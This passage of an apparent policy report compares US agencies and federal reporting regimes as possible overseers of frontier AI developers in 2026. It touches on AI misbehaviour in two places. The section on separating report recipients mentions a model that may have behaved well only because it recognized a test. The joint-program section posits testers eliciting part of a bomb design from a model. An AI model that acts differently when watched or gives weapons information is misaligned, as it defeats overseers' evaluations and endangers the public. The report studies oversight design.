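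Even before the ruling, the statutory protection did little to protect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress separated from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed dismissal only for the same three causes as at the FTC, and Hanson said he had been given none. A month earlier, the president had ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. He could change the commission's direction without abolishing it or moving it back into a department.

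### The Federal Trade Commission in 2026

The FTC shows how a formally independent agency works under these conditions. It still has five seats, and no party can hold more than three, according to the law firm Weil's *Same as the Old Boss*. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called it the "Trump-Vance FTC" even before the ruling let the president dismiss its members at will.

Two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal consumer law can override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026). *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda. The ruling probably did not cause this, because President Trump had already told the FTC to write such a statement in a December 2025 executive order. The commission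 was therefore taking instructions on AI while its members still had formal legal protection from removal.

The FTC's investigation of the developers is harder to judge. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026. On September 30, the day after technology executives signed the White House accord, an official confirmed that it covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Four days later, Trump made Ferguson a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

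Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

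The investigation is ordinary FTC work, although its timing looks bad. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a developer that exaggerates its safeguards may be deceiving customers. In July 2023, under Lina Khan, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about possible harm to consumers, which can't plausibly be blamed on President Trump. But the companies now have to answer a chairman who helps set White House policy toward them and whom the president can dismiss. Ferguson has also publicly doubted that AI companies are sincere in asking for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). If the FTC finds a violation at Anthropic, many people will suspect a political motive even if the evidence is good.

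The FTC could start a modest reporting program without waiting for Congress. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file annual or special reports, whether or not it suspects a violation. It used this power in 2024 to study the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and again in 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. It could ask developers about their training runs in the same way.

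FTC orders are a poor substitute for a statute for two reasons. First, an agency generally needs White House clearance to put identical questions to ten or more companies, so the FTC tends to question nine or fewer. BIS expected up to 15 filers in 2024, so the FTC's orders might not reach them all. Second, the fine for ignoring an order is less than $1,000 a day. Over the example company's 145-day run, that comes to less than $145,000, or about 0.02 percent of the run's cost.

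### Proposals for a new AI agency

The idea was most popular in 2023. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored a new agency to license the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an "independent oversight body" that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, audit them, and hold its own staff to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Other senators proposed commissions for large technology platforms that would have covered AI as one subject among many.

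The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote the most detailed proposal for a new agency in April 2024. Its model bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a Senate-confirmed administrator. The administration would have sorted models into levels of concern, partly by training compute, and required permits for the more dangerous ones. It would also have had emergency powers to stop a dangerous system, and its tracking of high-performance AI chip transfers would have helped it find unreported clusters.

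Congress has since lost interest in creating an independent agency. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their 2025 bill, and none of the main bills of 2026 would create a standalone regulator. The closest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which includes a study of where CAISI should be housed.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that an independent agency is no longer an option after the ruling, but that private auditors can supply some of the lost independence. The government would license the auditors for long terms, and the president could not summarily dismiss their managers. Outside experts could also check official claims like those behind the June shutdown of Fable, when the public had to choose between secret evidence and the company's account.

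Wilf-Townsend concedes that auditors also create problems. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when the factories they audited chose and paid them. Reports became more accurate, and pollution fell, when auditors were assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common fund and better supervised. An AI statute could require the same conditions.

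Better pay rules would not protect auditors from federal pressure. The FTC is investigating METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators, along with the companies whose models it tests. The president cannot dismiss METR's leaders, but federal officials can still make its work expensive and unpleasant. Licensing would give officials another way to pressure auditors, who would have to worry about renewal. Auditors could make a reporting program harder to manipulate, but someone in the government would still have to receive the filings and punish false ones.

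### The first years of the consumer bureau

A new agency also takes time to open. The CFPB is a useful comparison because Congress created it recently, gave it secure funding, and let it take staff from existing regulators.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2010 | President Obama signs the law; the Treasury begins setting up the bureau |
| July 2011 | The bureau opens, without a confirmed director |
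| September 2011 | About 660 employees |
| January 2012 | Obama appoints Richard Cordray during a Senate recess |
| July 2012 | First enforcement action, against Capital One |
| September 2012 | About 970 employees |
| July 2013 | The Senate confirms Cordray |

If Congress created an AI agency in June 2027 and it moved at the CFPB's pace, it would open in mid-2028 and bring its first case in mid-2029. The example company could finish five training runs of 145 days each in those two years. The delay could be shorter because about 15 companies would file, while the CFPB had to oversee thousands of lenders. But the CFPB inherited consumer laws and people who knew how to enforce them. An AI agency would have to write its rules first and compete with developers for engineers.

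The Senate could add to the delay by refusing to confirm the agency's head. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee for director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress weakened the bureau. Without a director, the bureau could not use some of its powers over payday lenders and other nonbank companies. Senators could do the same to an AI agency, so the statute should let career staff receive reports and issue routine fines while the top job is vacant.

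The CFPB spent about $120 million in fiscal 2011 and $300 million in fiscal 2012. The 2012 spending was roughly $310,000 per employee, or about $450,000 in today's prices. An independent agency would need its own lawyers, investigators, personnel office and computer security staff as well as engineers. At the CFPB's 2012 rate, an agency of 100 people would cost about $45 million a year, excluding secure rooms and computing. That is more than twice what the AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes for CAISI, but small compared with the $700 million cost of the example run. Congress could recover the money from developers through fees.

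Congress could give a new agency two advantages that the CFPB had. The CFPB could pay salaries comparable to the Fed's, well above the ordinary federal scale. It also got its funding from the Fed rather than through annual appropriations, an arrangement that the Supreme Court upheld in 2024.

That funding did not protect the bureau from its own leaders. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget director, told the staff to stop nearly all work and requested no money from the Fed for the next quarter. He then tried to dismiss most of the employees, but lawsuits delayed him. Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half that summer. Secure funding would protect an AI agency from a hostile budget committee only as long as the president wanted the agency to do its job.

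### A commission inside a department

Congress could get some of the benefits of a new independent agency more cheaply by putting a commission inside an existing department. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and natural gas pipelines, has been part of the Energy Department since 1977. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. By law, nobody elsewhere in the department can supervise its members or staff. The companies it regulates pay its costs.

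The Energy Secretary can propose a rule to FERC and set a deadline, but the commissioners decide. In 2017 Secretary Rick Perry proposed higher payments for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which would have helped coal and nuclear plants. FERC unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2018, although President Trump, who had appointed Perry, had also appointed four of the five commissioners.

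They did so when the law still appeared to protect their jobs. The Congressional Research Service counts FERC among the agencies whose members' protections against removal now look precarious. Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, resigned in April 2025 after the White House reportedly asked him to. A commissioner who voted against a president's favorite project today would have to consider that they might be fired.

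The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks from within the Treasury, may be a better model after *Slaughter*. The Treasury Secretary cannot block the comptroller's rules or intervene in cases against banks. The president can dismiss the comptroller at any time but must give the Senate reasons. These limits mostly apply to the secretary, so they are less vulnerable to the ruling than FERC's removal clause is. The duty to give reasons is only a mild deterrent. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the notice and reasons that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

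The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a commission to have a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before it acts. For AI reporting, a two-party vote would be useful before the commission raised the reporting threshold or excused a company from filing. Requiring one for routine work would be a mistake, because a president could stop the commission by removing enough members. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed one member, leaving it below its minimum membership.

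A reporting commission inside Commerce could borrow BIS's cleared staff and secure networks and CAISI's engineers from the start. The statute could keep the Secretary and the export-promotion staff away from its filings, which would address most of the conflict between promotion and regulation. The commission would probably cost less and open sooner than a free-standing agency. But several of the worst episodes of 2026, including the removal of CAISI's director after four days, came from the White House, and neither a commission inside Commerce nor a free-standing one could reliably prevent a repeat.

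## What do other federal reporting regimes show about the choice of agency?

Federal agencies already collect reports from banks, pilots, carmakers and laboratories. The four programs below differ in how they divide the work of collecting reports and punishing violations.

| Program | Who collects | Who enforces | Volume | Who can see the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious activity reports | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), in the Treasury | FinCEN, bank regulators and the Justice Department | 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 | Officials at hundreds of agencies |
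| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Usually over 10,000 a month | Anyone can read a selection, without names |
| Order on automated-vehicle crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | NHTSA | 522 crashes in the first ten and a half months | The public, except for details that companies mark confidential |
| Select agent program for dangerous pathogens | Health and agriculture departments | The same departments, with prosecutors for crimes | Roughly 200 incidents a year | Officials; most records are exempt from public-records requests |

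### Suspicious activity reports

A bank that suspects a customer of a crime such as money laundering must report it to FinCEN. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* lists nearly 29 million filings of all kinds in fiscal 2025 and the equivalent of 259 full-time employees, or about 112,000 filings per employee.

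Nobody could read that many reports, so FinCEN serves mainly as a searchable archive for other agencies. Officials at 464 agencies can search the reports, and users ran nearly 64 million searches in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators seem to use the reports more to build cases than to start them. At the IRS's criminal division, 88.6 percent of new cases had at least one filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing.

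An AI reporting office could not work this way. Nobody would be investigating the company in the earlier example when its April 15 notice arrived, so the office's own staff would have to spot any problems in the notice. They would have much more time for each notice because they would receive only about 60 a year.

Banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because they can pay enormous fines for missing a suspicious transaction but normally pay nothing for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) uses a formal model to show that very high fines can leave investigators with less information. Banks start reporting transactions they barely suspect, which makes the serious reports harder to find. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. FinCEN imposed only three fines in fiscal 2025, but they came to more than $1.3 billion,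 nearly all of it from TD Bank.

Banks also get little help in deciding what to leave out. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN can't tell banks which reports were useful because law enforcement agencies usually don't track this.

The cash reports have a different problem. The Treasury set their $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites GAO's estimate that an adjusted threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut each year's reports by at least 90 percent. GAO also found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports through FinCEN's portal over a decade. That figure probably understates their use, because agencies now run about 96 percent of their searches through their own systems. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations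 could have the same problem as computing gets cheaper, because more developers would cross it each year, including many well behind the frontier.

Strict enforcement can produce useful reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. The inspected banks later filed more reports, including more high-risk ones, especially if the inspection led to a reprimand or other action. Inspectors looked for particular transactions that a bank should have reported and asked why it had not. Such questions tell a bank more about what to report than the threat of a huge fine does, but asking them takes inspectors who know the subject.

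A developer could hardly over-report a training run, because the run either exceeds 10^26 operations or does not. Over-reporting is a bigger risk with safety tests and incidents. A company's lawyers might send hundreds of pages so that nobody could accuse it of leaving something out. The agency would then need engineers who could tell the company which information it doesn't need to send.

The reports that banks file with FinCEN are confidential, and a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one. But in 2020 BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organizations published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on leaked reports. A FinCEN official had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose such reports to a BuzzFeed reporter.

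FinCEN has also been careless about who gets copies of its data. As of 2019, it gave entire sets to 11 agencies, which opened them to about 35,000 users, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). FinCEN did not document its reviews of the agencies' requests or later check whether they still needed the data. It accepted the auditors' recommendations and now plans to reassess each agency every five years. Congress could forbid bulk copies of AI filings, since agencies would not need special software to search 60 notices.

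### The ownership register

FinCEN also runs a register of who owns companies. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress required most small companies to name their real owners, to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. FinCEN opened the register in January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted all American companies, which cut the number covered from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

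The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). In March the register held about 16.4 million reports, of which only about 15,000 came from foreign companies, so the deletion will remove most of its contents. A future administration that wanted the information would have to collect it again.

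Congress had not repealed the duty. The Treasury relied on a clause in the act that lets the Secretary exempt companies, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. To do so, the Secretary must find that the reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement, and get the written agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. All three officials serve the same president, which weakens this safeguard. Requiring a second agency's consent before Commerce raised an AI reporting threshold would have the same weakness.

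The register also had few committed users. Only six law enforcement agencies had access by March 2025, and three later left the pilot program. Searches dropped sharply in October 2024, before courts paused the reporting deadlines and before the exemption, though FinCEN attributes the drop to lawsuits and its own rule changes. An agency can more easily abandon a program if no other part of government relies on it.

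A law covering about 15 AI developers would not anger millions of small-business owners, so politicians would have less reason to withdraw it. But the developers have much better access to the White House than most small businesses do, and if the statute included a general power to exempt, they could use that access to seek exemptions. Congress could leave that power out, but it would then have to pass a new law to exempt anyone.

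### Pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

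The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975 and had NASA take over collecting the reports within a year. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA recognized its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program.

The FAA pays for the system and gives people a reason to use it. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended license, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The offer excludes crimes, accidents and anyone with another violation in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter and then destroy the original report. In 2012 the system's director said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports (NBAA, 2012).

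The system is also cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement* puts the contract for processing the reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. Airlines now forward about 85 percent of the reports to NASA after receiving them from their employees. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bars pilots from nonessential conversation during takeoff and landing.

But NASA does not verify the reports and can't make anyone fix a problem. The FAA has to act on the warnings, and it doesn't always do so. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not analyze it properly or act in time, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

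Several reporting systems had recorded thousands of these encounters. The FAA mostly examined them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to testimony in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The same witness said managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. Staff looking for violations can evidently miss a dangerous pattern in which nobody breaks a rule. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it checked only whether each notice was complete and on time.

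### Crash reports to a regulator with recall power

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 carmakers and technology companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA listed every company by name, so each had notice that the order applied to it. An AI agency could also name its 15 or so likely filers, though it would still have to look for others.

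NHTSA can fine a company and order a recall, but companies still reported 392 driver-assistance crashes and 130 driverless-car crashes by mid-May 2022. In October 2024, the agency cited four of the companies' crash reports when it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas over crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility.

In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later paid the agency $1.5 million and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Fear of punishment may have made Cruise less candid. But NHTSA could demand the missing facts and punish the omission, powers that NASA lacks over the people who report to it.

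The crash counts are a poor guide to which company is safest. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Other makers often hear of a crash only when a customer complains. An AI developer that monitored its models closely could likewise look more dangerous than a careless rival. The agency would need to know how each company looks for incidents as well as how many it finds.

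NHTSA issued the order under its general powers, so it could change the terms without going to Congress. In December 2024 Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended dropping the reporting requirement. Tesla disliked the requirement, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was then one of Trump's closest advisers.

NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the worst result was a towed car. These modest changes make it harder to compare crashes before and after June 2025, because a fall in reports could come from the new rules rather than safer cars. An AI agency that changed its questions every few quarters would have the same trouble tracking changes in developers' practices.

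### Regulators that run laboratories

Laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola virus or other listed pathogens and toxins must register with the federal select agent program. Two agencies run the program: the health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant inspection service. About 230 universities, companies and government laboratories have registered in recent years. They must immediately report any theft, loss or release, including possible exposures of their own staff. The departments inspect the laboratories and can suspend their work, and the FBI screens everyone with access to the pathogens.

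Both departments also run laboratories that the program regulates. GAO reported in 2017 that the program was therefore not fully independent. The program had taken some precautions, such as having the Agriculture Department's inspectors lead inspections at the CDC, but GAO found that it had mostly acted after outsiders raised concerns and had never formally assessed the risks of its structure. GAO noted that in Britain an independent safety agency regulates such laboratories.

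The CDC regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and also runs some of them, a conflict of interest that has mattered in practice. In June 2014, CDC scientists sent other CDC laboratories anthrax samples that they wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. The Energy Department would face a similar conflict if it ran AI reporting, because it shares computing clusters with developers at its own laboratories.

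GAO also found that the program had not identified which laboratory activities were most dangerous, so its inspectors might be spending their time on the wrong ones. Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that counting vials did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more. AI model weights are even easier to copy while leaving the original in place, so an AI inspector would learn more from access logs than from confirming that a company still had its weights.

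In the program's best-known enforcement case, Texas A&M University did not tell the CDC that a researcher had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent in 2006. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the infection the next year through a state public-records request. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university paid $1 million in 2008.

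### Should a separate agency collect the reports?

The main argument for having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules is that people describe their mistakes more openly to someone who can't punish them. The collecting agency would also have no reason to read reports only for violations. Aviation supports both points. The FAA itself concluded that pilots would not trust it, and it later missed a pattern of near-collisions while looking for violations.

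However, separation makes it harder to check a report and act on it. If NASA received the example company's claim that it used only 8 percent of its chips' speed, NASA could not demand the logs. Under the aviation system's rules, NASA would also have to withhold the company's name from the agency that could demand them.

NHTSA and the Italian bank supervisors are the best evidence that an agency can get useful reports from companies it has the power to punish. So a law does not need a separate body to collect basic facts about training runs, clusters and security measures. The company knows these facts, the agency can check many of them, and the risk of a fine gives the company a reason to report them accurately.

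Separating the recipient of reports from the regulator is more useful for doubts that engineers volunteer, such as a suspicion that a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. The aviation program suggests that engineers would share more of these suspicions with the government if they were promised limited immunity and reported to someone other than the regulator.

But the aviation program protects individuals, and one pilot is hard to identify among so many. Anyone who follows the AI industry would be able to identify the developer from a notice about a run on 100,000 chips, even without a name. With about 15 companies filing, the law could restrict who reads a filing and how they use it, but it could not make the filing anonymous. A confidential channel for employees would be closer to the aviation model, although a detailed account of one experiment might still narrow the source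 to a team of five.

### How much do staff size and secrecy matter?

A small staff can collect a very large number of reports. FinCEN handles millions, and an undated article from InvestigateWest describes a NASA team of about 10 part-time analysts. What a staff can do with the reports depends more on its expertise than its size. NASA's analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and its reporting system has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organizations that could fix a problem. The FAA has tens of thousands of employees but did not act on the danger at Reagan National. An AI reporting office could stay small if its engineers were good.

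A very small expert staff is also easy to disrupt. According to press reports, layoffs at NHTSA in February 2025 removed about three of the roughly seven people in its automated-vehicle safety office. CAISI would have the same weakness. Congress could require the agency to keep a minimum number of technical staff and to tell the committees when it falls below that number.

Confidentiality matters most when reporting is voluntary. NHTSA's crash reports are mandatory, so companies keep filing them even though the agency publishes much of what it receives. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash and the software version, and Tesla has routinely done so. An AI agency could similarly publish which companies filed on time while keeping their plans and security measures secret.

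Publishing the names would also help the agency find missing reports. The Sunshine Project could expose Texas A&M because the school, as a public university, had to release its records. Private AI developers have no such duty, but their employees, cloud suppliers and rivals often know roughly who is training a large model and could notice who was missing from a public list of filers.

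## Could several agencies share the work?

None of the candidates has both the engineers to judge a training run and the legal power to make a company explain it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on AI safety talks with China, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows the most about testing models but cannot regulate anyone, while the security agencies have legal powers but less experience with frontier models. The Energy Department is a partial exception, because it controls nuclear secrets and already tests frontier models for them.

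The gap can exist inside one department. BIS and CAISI both belong to Commerce, but CAISI had little influence when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. If Congress wants the engineers' views to count, it will have to specify who sees each report, by when, and who makes the decision.

Congress often divides work among agencies. The average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Biber (2012) calls this a fundamental problem because there will always be a question of how much to combine and how much to separate. Congress could have one agency receive all AI reports and pass them on, have two agencies run a joint program, or give a regulator its own laboratory.

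### One agency receives every report

In the simplest arrangement, companies file with one agency, and other agencies read the parts they understand best. BIS might receive the notices, CAISI might read the red-team results, and CISA might read about how companies protect their model weights. Only BIS could demand more information or impose a fine.

The statute would have to specify who may read the reports and what each reader may use them for, and apply the same confidentiality rules to all of them. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) describes a 2005 agreement that does some of this. It lets FERC, the energy regulator, request confidential trading data from the agency that regulates futures markets, and it specifies who else may see the data.

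The main risk is that the other agencies' advice arrives too late or makes no difference. The Minerals Management Service apparently decided to approve drilling in the Gulf of Mexico before the government's ocean scientists raised their environmental concerns. Congress can choose how much force to give advice, and Freeman and Rossi rank the options from weakest to strongest.

| Force of the advice | Existing example | Equivalent for AI reports |
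| --- | --- | --- |
| The lead agency may ask for it | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult others before registering a pesticide | BIS may ask CAISI about a filing |
| The lead agency must ask for it | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could harm protected species | BIS must ask CAISI about every filing |
| The lead agency must also reply | EPA must publish the Agriculture Department's timely comments on pesticide rules, with its response | BIS must answer CAISI in writing |
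| The lead agency must follow it unless the law prevents this | FERC, on other agencies' recommendations for hydropower licenses | BIS must ask CAISI's questions unless it finds a legal obstacle |
| The lead agency needs consent | The Interior Department needs EPA's agreement to its rules on coal mining waste | BIS cannot close a filing until CAISI agrees |

A duty to reply in writing would suit most AI filings. It takes little time, leaves a record for congressional committees, and doesn't let CAISI delay BIS indefinitely. Congress could go further for follow-up questions and require BIS to ask any that CAISI's engineers want answered, since an unnecessary question burdens the company far less than an unnecessary fine.

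### Two agencies run a joint program

Commerce and Energy already have a written agreement on testing AI, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Energy leads tests for nuclear and radiological threats and carries out classified tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads most unclassified testing and negotiates with companies for access to their models. Energy also promises its "best effort" to give Commerce time on its supercomputers.

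Sponsors of the TEST AI Act wanted to require similar cooperation by law. Senator Luján's office argues in its *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) that NIST knows how to manage AI risks, while Energy is the only federal agency with enough computing power to build and test advanced systems. The *TEST AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have required a memorandum giving NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities. A 2025 version (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the secretaries of Commerce and Energy 180 days to sign one. Both bills are about shared testing facilities, and neither would require companies to report anything.

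A memorandum is a weak basis for a reporting program. The 2024 agreement is not legally binding, provides no money, and expires after five years unless the two departments renew it. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice. They seem willing to work together on research. NIST has since signed another agreement with Energy's Office of Science under the Genesis Mission, and ExecutiveGov reported that they were still discussing further collaboration. But the departments have not yet had to agree on how to treat a company that does not want to report.

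Freeman and Rossi's best example of a failed agreement concerns power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year. It had little effect, and applicants still went from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with firm timelines, one shared record and different lead agencies. Freeman and Rossi think well of the second agreement, though they wrote less than three years after it began.

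Joint rules are stronger because they bind companies as well as agencies, and an agency cannot change them without another round of public comment. They are uncommon, at 3.9 percent of federal rules in 2010. The best-known case began in 2009, when EPA and the highway safety agency NHTSA set standards together for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. Their engineers formed joint teams and checked each other's cost models, and NHTSA revised parts of its own using EPA's research. But President Obama had announced the policy himself, so both agencies knew what he wanted. Freeman had worked as a White House adviser on some of the initiatives in the article, so its favorable verdict calls for some caution.

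For AI, a joint rule would be most useful for definitions. GAO lists agreeing on common terms among its leading practices for cooperation between agencies. If Commerce counted initial training and fine-tuning as one run and Energy counted them separately, the same model could exceed the threshold at one department but not the other.

A bill creating a joint program would also be harder to pass, because it would probably go to the committees that oversee each department. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

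### A filing at Commerce and Energy

Suppose Congress turned the 2024 agreement into a reporting program. Commerce would receive the notices and deal with companies, while Energy would check the computing figures and review anything related to nuclear weapons. The departments would have to agree on each step. The example company files on April 15 and starts training on May 1.

| Deadline | Step | What could delay it | What the statute could provide |
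| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 17 | Commerce shares the notice with Energy | Lawyers have to negotiate protection for trade secrets | Authority to share, with penalties for leaks that cover laboratory contractors |
| April 29 | The departments send the company one set of questions | Energy's experts are busy with other work | Money for Energy's reviewers; Commerce can proceed alone if Energy is late |
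| May 29 | The company answers | Part of the answer may be a nuclear secret, which Commerce's ordinary system cannot hold | A secure channel straight to Energy |
| June 12 | The departments agree on what to do next | Commerce's engineers lack the clearances to see Energy's evidence | Clearances for several CAISI engineers before the program opens |
| June 19 | Someone settles any disagreement | Nobody has the power to do so | A named official for each subject |

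The trade-secrets delay is a real possibility, because the 2024 agreement leaves the departments' lawyers to work out later how to protect companies' information. If those talks took three months, Energy would not see the April notice until mid-July.

The delay in June is the hardest to prevent. Suppose the company discloses that its testers got an earlier model to describe part of a bomb design. Energy's weapons experts and CAISI's engineers could reasonably disagree about when to test the new model. The weapons experts think the description is dangerous and want to test a partly trained version immediately. The engineers want to wait until September because they expect a model 30 percent of the way through training to reveal little.

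Energy can explain its concern only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, but Commerce is the department that asks companies for access. The joint program has therefore recreated the gap it was supposed to close, because the officials who can ask for the test do not know why it is urgent. If the dispute goes to the two secretaries and they take three months to resolve it, the training run will be almost finished.

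Congress could avoid this by giving Energy the final say on nuclear questions and Commerce the final say on everything else. Commerce would have a day or two to forward Energy's request to test a model for nuclear risks, and would have to do so even if its own engineers disagreed. Some cases would not fit either category, such as a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack into a nuclear plant. For those, the statute could let either department order a test but require both to agree before restricting the model.

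### A regulator with its own laboratory

Congress could instead leave every decision to one regulator and have a separate laboratory do the analysis. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has published two proposals that could provide such a laboratory, though neither is mainly about reporting.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI does good work but is too small to assess the most serious risks independently or advise the president in an emergency. It proposes an enlarged center, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lower annual figure is more than three times what the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize.

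CAISI+ would have its own computing facility, disconnected from outside networks and secure enough to resist foreign governments, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which spies would want to steal. Such a facility takes a long time to build, so the proposal calls for work to begin before the need is urgent. The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, enough to test a finished model but not to repeat its training. Energy's laboratories would provide more computing for less sensitive tests.

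The proposal defers the question of legal powers, asking the White House to study whether the center needs subpoena power, guaranteed access to models or authority over computing. Until Congress granted some of these, CAISI+ would widen the gap between the center's expertise and its authority. Its director would also become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. That might have made CAISI harder to ignore in June 2026, but it would also bring the center closer to the White House officials who stopped it from publishing.

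The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes putting the new staff outside the civil service, in a federally funded research center sponsored by Commerce. An outside organization would run the center under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal gives no budget for the full version but points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

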